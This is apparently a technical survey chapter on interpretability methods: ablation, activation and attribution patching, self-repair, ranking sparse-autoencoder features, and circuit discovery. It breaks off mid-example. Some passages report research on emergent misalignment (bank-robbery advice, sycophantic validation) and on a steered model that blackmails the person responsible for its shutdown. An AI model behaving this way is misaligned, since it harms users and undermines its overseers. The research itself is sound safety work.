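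A unit's effect can even be the opposite of what its apparent meaning suggests. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) searched four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". They then measured how each direction affected the model's verdict on factual statements. One or two neurons per model accounted for just over half of the effect. Some of the other directions had no effect, and some pushed towards the wrong answer.

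### Changing a unit and measuring the effect

Necessity and sufficiency need an intervention. Let $M(x)$ be a number that measures the behaviour on prompt $x$, such as the logit difference between two names. An ablation replaces the activation of unit $u$ with a chosen value $\tilde u$, lets the rest of the network run on, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta_u = M\big(x \mid u \leftarrow \tilde u\big) - M(x)$$

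Zero ablation uses $\tilde u = 0$, and mean ablation uses the unit's average over a set of prompts. Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a different prompt. Call $x$ the clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and $x'$ the corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. An experimenter can patch in either direction:

$$\text{noising: } M\big(x \mid u \leftarrow u(x')\big) - M(x), \qquad \text{denoising: } M\big(x' \mid u \leftarrow u(x)\big) - M(x')$$

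Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that noising tests whether a unit is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. In the small network, noising $a$ has an effect of 0 and denoising it has an effect of 1. If the later unit computed $\min(a, b)$ instead, the results would swap, because noising either input would remove the whole output and denoising only one would restore none of it.

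Both kinds of structure seem to occur in real models. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran both tests on the connections between GPT-2 small's components, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. When only denoising picked out the connections into a component, they came almost entirely from heads that shared a function, as backups would. When only noising picked them out, they tended to come from heads with different functions, all of which the component needed.

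Patching in a late unit's activation from the clean run can be sufficient to restore the answer even if that unit computed little of it, because the activation carries the results of what earlier layers computed from the clean prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the pair by raising the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, although the model also needs the head to produce "Prize" when nothing is patched.

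Steering is also an intervention, but it often sets a unit to values the unit never takes on its own. In the small network, $a$ is never negative. Setting it to −1 turns the behaviour off, which might be useful, even though the behaviour continues when $a$ is ablated. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model relied on that direction for the prompt in question.

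### The metric, the prompts and the replacement value

The size of an effect depends on the experimenter's choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing either the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could change which parts seemed important.

Whether a part appears to matter can depend on the metric. Besides the logit difference, Wang and colleagues measured the probability of the right name, which averaged 49%. Suppose that with some head disabled, "Mary", the right name, has a probability of 49% and "John" 1.4%, and that the working head raises the logits of both names by 1. The logit difference is the same either way, so the head has no effect by that metric, but it raises the probability of "Mary" to 71%. A head that promotes names in general would behave like this, and whether it matters depends on whether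 the behaviour is "predict a name" or "predict the right name".

The choice of prompts is just as important, because patching finds only the units that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that deal with the language and may miss the machinery for recalling facts. The results also hold only for prompts like the ones tested. For example, $a$ would be necessary after all on a prompt where $b$ stayed at 0.

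Wang and colleagues found that replacing a unit's output with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the unit's average output. They instead replaced it with an average taken over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have kept whatever those sentences have in common, including the repetition of a name, which the circuit detects.

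Ahmad and colleagues put all the possible replacement values on one scale. For a true statement and a matching false one, let $m$ be the midpoint of a neuron's two activations, and let $\Delta$ be its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on the current one. Replacing the activation with $v$ is then a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the other prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. When the model reads the true statement, $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$, so zero ablation is a dose of −2. This pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does, rather than removing its information about truth. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can still be large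 for a pair of prompts with little contrast.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Every one of these measurements needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching estimates them all from a single set of gradients. Write the patch as a change $\delta = u(x') - u(x)$. Taylor's theorem expands the metric around the unit's current activation:

$$M(u + \delta) = M(u) + \nabla_u M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta + \dots$$

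The gradient $\nabla_u M$ is the rate at which the metric changes with each number in the activation, and $H$ contains the second derivatives. Keeping only the linear term gives the estimate, which is the activation difference times the gradient:

$$\hat\Delta_u = \big(u(x') - u(x)\big) \cdot \nabla_u M$$

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, saves computation by finding $\nabla_u M$ for every unit in one backward pass through the network.

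The estimate would be exact if the metric changed linearly between the two activations, but in the small network it doesn't. At the clean point, $a + b = 2$ is already past the cut-off, so the gradient is 0 for both inputs. At the baseline it is 1 for both. Attribution from the clean point therefore gives each input 0, and attribution from the baseline gives each input 1, a total of 2 for an output that rises by only 1. Both estimates are right for one input at a time, since the zeros match the ablations and the ones match the denoising results, but adding them up gives the wrong effect for the two inputs together.

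Integrated gradients handle the joint change by averaging the gradient along a path. Let $z_0$ be all the activations at the baseline and $z_1$ all the activations on the clean prompt. Unit $u$ then receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_u = \big(u_1 - u_0\big) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_u M\big(z_0 + t\,(z_1 - z_0)\big)\, dt$$

In the small network the path is $a = b = t$, so the output is $\min(1, 2t)$. The gradient for $a$ is 1 until $t = 0.5$ and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Each input gets 0.5, and together they account for the whole change in the output. In practice, researchers average the gradient at a few points along the path. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoints of equal steps, which are more accurate than the endpoints for the same number of gradient evaluations. Two midpoints, at $t = 0.25$ and $t = 0.75$, give exactly 0.5 here.

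That 0.5 is a share of the credit, and neither ablating $a$ nor restoring $a$ would give that value. If only $a$ moves along the path while $b$ stays at 1, the average gradient is 0, and integrated gradients gives the same result as ablation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use this one-at-a-time version because they want an accurate substitute for patching. A published score labelled "integrated gradients" could come from either version.

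Zhang and Wang also compared attribution patching's estimates with the effects measured by real patching, for attention heads and other components in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. Attribution patching underestimated the effect of one head in GPT-2 small by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th instead of seventh. Estimates can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that its scores for connections between components were about double the real effects.

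Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond to the patch. They correct for this by adding the second-order term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, which requires one more backward pass. On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, this cut the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five steps reduced it to 3%. In Pythia-410M, the patch was too large for a single second-order step, and the correction doubled the error.

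### Why important parts can look unimportant

An effect of zero can come from redundancy or from saturation, and different tests expose them. With $a = b = 1$, the units are redundant. Ablating either one leaves $y$ unchanged because the other is enough, and $y$ falls only when both are removed. Now let $a = 2$ and $b = 0$. The gradient for $a$ is still 0 because the output is past its cut-off, but ablating $a$ takes $y$ from 1 to 0. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses this one-input case to show why a gradient at a single point measures contribution poorly. Ablating a single unit can reveal a contribution that saturation hides from the gradient, but not one hidden by redundancy.

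Saturation is common in attention because the softmax is nearly flat when a weight is near 0 or 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only when its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. A change of this size raises the weight to about 0.5, while the gradient at the starting point predicts a rise of 0.007. *AtP* (2024) found many such misses among queries and keys, and greatly reduced them by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

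The best-known measured case of redundancy comes from the Mary circuit. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. These heads change their output when the name movers are disabled, whereas $b$ in the small network keeps the same value when $a$ disappears. Researchers call this change self-repair.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so encourages it to develop backups. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so it must have another cause. They measured both the total and the direct effect of ablating a layer. The total effect is the change in the logit when later layers can change their outputs in response.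 The direct effect holds later layers at their original outputs and counts only what the ablated layer itself had added to the logit. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer also deprives later layers of input. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the rest of the network restored about 70% of the lost logit.

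Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned this gap into a measure for single attention heads:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. On ordinary text, many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, and the model predicted better without the head. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by that size leaves the remaining components larger than before.

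When other parts of a model compensate for an ablated unit, how much the unit matters depends on how they compensate. Suppose a unit adds 1 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3. There might be a backup that adds 0.7 only when the unit is missing. In that case the unit contributes 1 in normal operation, and ablation understates its contribution. Or a later unit might always subtract 0.7 times whatever the first one adds. Then the first unit's net contribution is 0.3, which ablation measures correctly.

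Ablating a part to several different degrees can show whether another part is a backup or a counterweight, which a single ablation can't do. Ahmad and colleagues ablated the neurons that carry most of the true-or-false verdict at different strengths and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with ablation strength, whereas a backup that switches on would have produced a bend. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three strengths predicted those at two others with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

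The heads in the Mary circuit that lower the right name's score also act as counterweights. When an experimenter removes the name movers, these heads have less to suppress, so the score recovers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in that circuit to two of these heads. Ahmad and colleagues argue that all self-repair is the release of counterweights. They attribute at most 4.5% of it to normalisation, though on a different task from Rushing and Nanda's. The general claim is still a conjecture, because their evidence covers only one kind of question, read at one token, and seven of the ten heads they could test in the Mary circuit.

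### What the tests cost

Ablating the 1,048,576 features in Sarkar and Deka's largest dictionary one at a time on 200 prompts would take about 210 million forward passes. At a hundred passes a second, that is 24 days for one layer of a small model. Attribution takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, or 600 passes, however many features there are.

The 210 million is an upper bound, because an experimenter can skip features that are already at zero, where zeroing changes nothing. If 100 features are active at the last token of each prompt, testing only those in a single layer takes 20,000 passes. With prompts of 500 tokens, testing the active features at every token in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B would take 260 million. One backward pass can still cover all of those features, given a dictionary for every layer and enough memory.

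More accurate estimates take more compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that computing integrated gradients one head at a time takes about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters. Researchers usually compromise by screening every unit with attribution and running real interventions only on the highest scorers. This catches units that attribution overrated but misses important ones that it scored near zero. How well the screen works also depends on the replacement value, since Sarkar and Deka's attribution scores agreed far better with patching than with zero or mean ablation.

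### What a relevance claim has to state

A complete claim that a part matters specifies the unit, the token position, the metric, the clean prompts and what the experimenter compared them with. It also specifies the replacement value, the direction of the patch, whether the unit changed alone or with others, and whether later layers could respond. The effect size should come with its spread across prompts, because self-repair varies so much between prompts that an average may describe few of them. If the effect size is an estimate, readers also need to know where the experimenter took the gradient and how well the estimates matched real interventions.

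For the name movers, the claim would be roughly that the logit difference between the two names falls by 5% on average when an experimenter replaces the outputs of all three heads at once with their averages over matching sentences that contain three unrelated names. This result is for GPT-2 small, on sentences built from 15 templates, with later layers free to respond. Those heads contribute most of the answer when the model is intact, so it would be a mistake to shorten the claim to "the name movers hardly matter".

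## Ranking features by their effect on behaviour

A researcher trying to explain one behaviour with a dictionary of two million features can realistically test perhaps a thousand of them. Attribution is one way to choose the thousand with little compute. Researchers have used several others, and which features go untested depends on the method they choose.

### Features that became more active

OpenAI first ranked features by their change in activation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). Betley et al. (2025) had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on code with security holes also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues got the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who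 needed money quickly.

They looked for the cause using an SAE for one middle layer, with 2.1 million features. On 44 test prompts, they measured each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much it had risen. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, adding a multiple of the feature's direction at every token, and another model graded the answers. They retested the most promising features, adjusting the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept ten. Even at one answer per prompt, steering with 1,000 features takes 44,000 answers, compared with 92 million for all 2.1 million features.

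Adding any of the ten features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. It was also useful as a warning sign, because its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment tests still gave a score of zero.

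Each feature's number is its rank by activation increase, so we can use the numbers to judge how well this low-compute score worked. The toxic persona feature was number 10, and the other nine features in the final ten were 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. None of the nine features whose activation rose most made the final ten, and a shortlist of 100 would have missed six of those that did. The method succeeded because its shortlist was long, at 1,000 features. Nobody tested the features ranked below that, so some of them could also have had strong effects.

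Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a model could grade it, and they could compare the same model before and after brief, narrow fine-tuning that probably changed little else.

Ranking by increase also leaves out features whose loss matters. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. The one that fell furthest is strongly active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1%. But subtracting many of the most effective of these features from the original model did little to misalign it, so a test of only whether a feature can produce the misbehaviour would have rejected them.

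### Scoring features by attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, explain why OpenAI wanted a better score than the change in a feature's activation between two models. The features whose activation changes most do not necessarily cause the behaviour, so the shortlist can miss the ones that do. The comparison also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves, and an investigator often has only one model.

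Their replacement needs only the misbehaving model. They chose prompts to which the model sometimes gave bad answers and sometimes good ones, and sampled one of each. They then used attribution to estimate how much each feature's activity on the prompt had raised the probability of each answer. A feature's score is the difference between the two estimates, averaged over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of answers. Taking the difference should largely cancel the effect of anything the two answers share, such as their topic.

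Attribution multiplies the gradient by how far the feature is from its average level. Suppose feature X would raise the log-probability of the bad answer by 2 for each unit of activation, but is at its average level. Feature Y would raise it by only 0.5 per unit, but is 3 units above average. X scores 0 and Y scores 1.5. Y therefore explains the model's answer better, though X might still be the better feature to steer with.

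They tried this on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on another that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. For each model, they steered with the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by activation change. The attribution list contained more features that increased or decreased the behaviour, and its average effect was larger. The comparison slightly disadvantages activation change, which had worked with a shortlist of 1,000, but a score that needs a shorter list is useful when steering takes the most compute.

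The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. It also had the strongest steering effect in each list, with a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undesirable validation. GPT-5 summarised the texts that activate it most as long political argument. When Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with it, the answers became aggressive and incendiary, so they named it the "provocative" feature. A researcher who had read only its top activating texts would have had little reason to connect it with flattery or bad health advice.

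### Most active features have little measured effect

Sarkar and Deka found far more active features than influential ones in their largest dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, and they also measured how this gap changes with dictionary size. Across seven dictionaries for the same layer, the size increased 64-fold, from 16,384 features. The number of active features rose 15.6-fold, but the number they counted as causally active rose only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. The smallest dictionary had 49 active features for each causally active one, and the largest had 175. If this holds generally, choosing features because they are active works worse in larger dictionaries.

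The size of the gap depends on the threshold for "causally active". Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary would pass, which fixed the starting count at 328 in advance, so only the growth from there is a finding. They had planned to treat the result as robust if the count grew less than tenfold for at least four of five thresholds, but it did for only three. With thresholds at 0.3 and 0.1 times the original, the count grew 12-fold and 21-fold. At 0.1 times, the number of causally active features grew faster than the number of active ones. Sarkar and Deka argue that signal and noise are inseparable at such low scores, but they record the check as failed. An appendix reports growth of only 4.0- to 4.7-fold for thresholds that overlap this range, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold figure.

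The result also depends on sparsity. The dictionaries in the main experiment all use about the same number of features per token. In another set, where wider dictionaries use more features per token, the number of causally active features rose from 328 to 28,801. Sarkar and Deka reasonably attribute this to the change in sparsity, so the 4.35-fold figure doesn't apply to wider dictionaries in general.

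They also estimate how many causally active features there would be in an unlimited dictionary, by fitting the curve

$$N(m) = \kappa\,\big(1 - e^{-m/\tau}\big)$$

where $m$ is the dictionary's size, $\kappa$ is the ceiling and $\tau$ sets how fast the count approaches it. The estimate is $\kappa \approx 1{,}990$, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 4,225 by one method and from 545 to 5,130 by another. Both intervals include ceilings below the 1,427 features already counted. The fit has two unknowns and uses only four dictionaries, because the count fell to 171 at 65,536 features before recovering, and Sarkar and Deka left out everything up to that minimum. In the last doubling of dictionary size, the count went from 763 to 1,427. A curve close to its ceiling should have grown much less.

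They set the threshold for causally active features separately for each model, at the point that 2% of the scores exceed. Both dictionaries have 16,384 features, so they count exactly 328 causally active features in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, although the larger model has about 3.5 times as many parameters. Any two models with dictionaries of this size would have tied. Applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller model's scores is a better test, and it gives 336. This suggests that the two sets of scores are similar near the cut-off, but it comes from one dictionary per model and doesn't show that the ceilings are equal.

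The choice of prompts for a ranking matters at least as much as the threshold. Marks and others had identified 56 features that a small model, Pythia-70M, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. When Sarkar and Deka ranked features by attribution on sentences for that task, the top 5% included 55 of the 56. A ranking on general text recovered only 4% of them. The high overlap on the task sentences is partly due to similar methods, since Marks and others had also used attribution. But the low recovery on general text shows why features have to be ranked on prompts where the behaviour occurs.

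### Predicting an effect from a feature's connections

Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes directly. To find those words, they multiply the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, a technique called the logit lens. Two features can match in both respects and still affect the model's behaviour differently. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two features in its middle layers, A and B, were active on the same token, and both appeared to mean "green". Suppressing feature B changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing feature A had no effect.

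Features A and B differ in which later features they drive. To rank these connections, Goel and colleagues combined the strength of the weights between each pair of features with the pair's tendency to be active together. Feature A mostly feeds features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as those used in web pages. Feature B feeds features for colour names, including one for saying the word "green". Goel and colleagues then asked the model for the hex value of green, a question for which feature A ought to matter. Suppressing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

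To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing just one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates by how likely each was to be that one. The normalised rank is

$$\frac{\text{place in the ranking} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

so 0 means that the model always put the right feature first, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

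| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and directly promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With five candidates, 0.457 corresponds to an average place of 2.8 and 0.355 to 2.4, compared with 3.0 for guessing. This gain is modest, and ten groups are too few to measure it precisely, even though Opus ranked each group several times. The two standard descriptions were bound to do badly, because Goel and colleagues had picked features that looked alike by those descriptions. The test measures how well a method chooses between similar features, and gives little evidence of how well it would find good candidates among millions.

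Breaking ties can still be useful in a safety audit. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where an assistant facing shutdown could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to be about discussing it. Of the features tested, only that one made the model blackmail when strengthened.

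Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, make predictions from the weights, without running the model on any text. In one test, they chose features whose most strongly promoted words form a tight group, such as variants of "cold". They ablated each feature on the text that activated it most and measured the change in the score of its top word. The change was larger than for a matched control feature in 88–100% of pairs. Typical changes were 0.8 to 7.1 logits for the chosen features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The weights can therefore be used to predict which word a feature promotes, but not whether promoting that word matters to the behaviour under study.

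Liu and Deng also used the weights to find features that affect which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. These features might not promote any recognisable word, so a ranking based on output words would miss them. Ablating features that should control what a head searches for changed its attention more than ablating control features did, with a median ratio of at least 43. For features that should attract attention to a token, the median ratio was between 9 and 37.

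### Choosing features to steer with

Features that work well for steering are often different from those that recognise a concept in the text. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens it promotes most according to the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they calculate

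$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

and subtract the value of $P$ without steering. Gemma 2's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so the bracket stays above 0.99 even for a token ranked 1,000th. In practice, the output score is close to the probability that the next token is one of the words the feature should promote.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores, and features in the last third tended to have high output scores. A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. When Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word were "primary". A feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was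 a mess.

About 60% of the features had output scores below 0.01. Removing them raised the average number of relevant tokens in each steered text by about 0.4, from between 0.5 and 0.6. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the score and the outcome both use the same 20 tokens. AxBench is a more independent benchmark, in which a language model judges whether the steered text expresses the concept, stays fluent and follows the instruction.

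| AxBench score, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as first published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published scores. Compared with their own rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered average also excludes every concept whose feature failed the test, whereas the scores for rival methods cover all the concepts. Asking the model was still about twice as effective. The output score seems to identify features that steer well, but a user who wants a particular concept may find that no feature for it passes.

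Correlation with a behaviour is also a poor basis for choosing which features to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found this across several steering methods and tasks. Features close to the direction a probe had learned for a concept tended to steer about as well as the top-ranked features. Feature splitting would explain this, because a dictionary that splits a concept across several features leaves some useful ones below the top of the ranking.

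### One feature, different effects

A ranking gives each feature one number, averaged over prompts. If a feature raises the right answer's score by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is 0. Sarkar and Deka avoid this by averaging the size of each effect without its sign. Dupre la Tour and Mossing keep the sign so they can see which behaviour a feature favours, but this allows opposite effects to cancel.

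*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied how much a feature's effect varies between contexts. The researchers removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts, recorded the change in the logits of the whole vocabulary, and checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction. Of the 10,632 features that were selected for recalling which country a city is in and had enough data to judge, only 25 had a consistent direction. Of 239 features active in tasks such as copying or following a rule given in the prompt, 3 did. Hoang and colleagues think this is because these features support an operation whose result depends on the prompt. For example, a feature that helps to copy a word has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

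These features can still matter a great deal. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words and the model has to apply them. Removing nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. Hoang and colleagues found the nine without using a causal score. They looked for features that were active on at least 90% of the examples, across prompts with different words. Activity can therefore help find important features if the prompts vary everything except the operation being studied. The evidence comes from one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

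Even features with very simple meanings vary in their effects. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features tied to one word and its variants. They ablated these features one layer at a time, across seven combinations of model and dictionary. In 178 of the 208 layers, this lowered the word's score significantly more than ablating controls did. But the effects were usually small. Ablation changed the score by more than 0.1 logits for only 13% of ordinary-noun features, compared with 58% of number features.

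Ablating early and late layers had different kinds of effect. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating late-layer features damaged the word's final score 13 to 30 times as much as ablating early ones, depending on the dictionary. In Gemma-3-1B, the ratio was only about three to four. In both models, early ablations caused more disruption in the layers that followed. The choice of dictionary also seemed to matter. With the LlamaScope family of dictionaries, the word stayed within twice its original rank after 96–98% of ablations, compared with 62–71% for most of the GemmaScope dictionaries. Cho and colleagues attribute this difference to how the dictionaries were trained, but the full-depth tests used Llama-based models for LlamaScope and Gemma models for GemmaScope, so the models themselves could account for some of it.

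A single cut-off for all layers is therefore risky. Sarkar and Deka found that, in Gemma-2-2B, a feature needed an attribution score 20 times as high in layer 1 as in layer 23 to be in the top 2% for its layer. The same cut-off in every layer would fill the shortlist with features from early layers.

### Which scores predict an intervention

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested the competing scores. They first prove that how a feature's activity varies with the output does not, in general, determine the effect of changing the feature. As with probes, a number can merely copy another one that the model uses. If $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ and the output is $x_2$, a regression of the output on $x_1$ has a slope of 1, although raising $x_1$ alone does nothing. Comparing $x_1$ with the output on ordinary prompts never reveals the mistake,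 but one backward pass does, because the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is 0.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by a statistical measure of importance calculated from activations. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, although it changed the activation four times as much as ablating the 23rd-ranked feature. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403. The gradient approximately predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so the evidence is in their full comparison across eleven tasks.

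They tested whether each score could predict if ablating a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. They also checked how often each score picked the candidate with the strongest steering effect when steering by the feature's highest observed activation.

| Model | Right sign: attribution | Right sign: regression | Strongest found: attribution | Strongest found: activation statistic | Strongest found: regression |
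|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The regression does worse than a coin toss on the sign test because it often predicts no effect, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. It uses only the last token, where many of the features are never active. This limit makes the gap look wider than it would if the regression could use every token. The results for the strongest feature are more informative about ranking. Attribution identified it in 16 of 28 cases, compared with 3 for the activation statistic and 1 for the regression.

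Guo and colleagues also used each method to select up to ten features per task, then ablated that method's features together on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or regression in every comparison. They also had larger effects than the sets chosen by the activation statistic in three of the four models, but smaller effects in Gemma-2-2B.

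Attribution becomes less accurate as the intervention gets bigger. For small steering steps, the typical ratio of the real effect to the estimate was 1.00. When Guo and colleagues steered by five times a feature's highest activation, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most features. OpenAI's follow-up study steered with vectors 0.4 times as long as a typical activation, and a linear estimate may not hold for steering that strong. Guo and colleagues also measured the probability of a known, short answer, which is a much simpler outcome than misalignment in free-form text. For misalignment in free-form text, the best evidence is still Dupre la Tour and Mossing's two case studies.

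Attribution on prompts that show the behaviour is the best-supported way to shortlist features from a dictionary of millions. It reliably identifies whether a feature promotes or suppresses the behaviour, but it picks the strongest feature only a little more than half the time. When choosing features for steering, testing them on a neutral prompt helps to narrow the shortlist further. Connections and weights help to explain what a feature does, but they have not yet been shown to rank a whole dictionary. Ranking features by how much their activation changes can work if the shortlist is long enough.

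All of these scores rate features individually, so they can miss features that compensate for each other. Testing features in pairs could find them, but a dictionary of two million features contains about two trillion pairs.

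## Searching for the circuit behind a behaviour

Circuit discovery tests whole sets of connected parts, whereas scores for single features or heads leave out the connections. Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input and the output. An edge runs from one node to any later node that reads its output from the residual stream. Later nodes read everything that earlier ones have added, so almost every pair has an edge. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes and about 32,000 edges, counting a head's query, key and value as separate inputs.

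A circuit is a subset of this graph that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. To run a circuit on a prompt, an experimenter leaves its edges unchanged and replaces the activations passing along all the other edges, usually with those from a corrupted prompt.

### What a good circuit has to satisfy

Wang and colleagues, who traced the Mary-and-John circuit by hand, proposed three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average score on the task when only circuit $C$ works normally, and let $M$ be the full model. A circuit is faithful if it does about as well as the model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. It is complete if the two also stay close when an experimenter removes the same parts from both:

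$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every subset } K \text{ of } C$$

It is minimal if it has no idle parts. For every part $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other parts in the circuit whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K$$

An imaginary model with six units and four prompts shows how these can differ. The model answers a prompt correctly if at least one unit that can handle it is working.

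| Unit | A | B | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts it can handle | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 1 | 4 | none |

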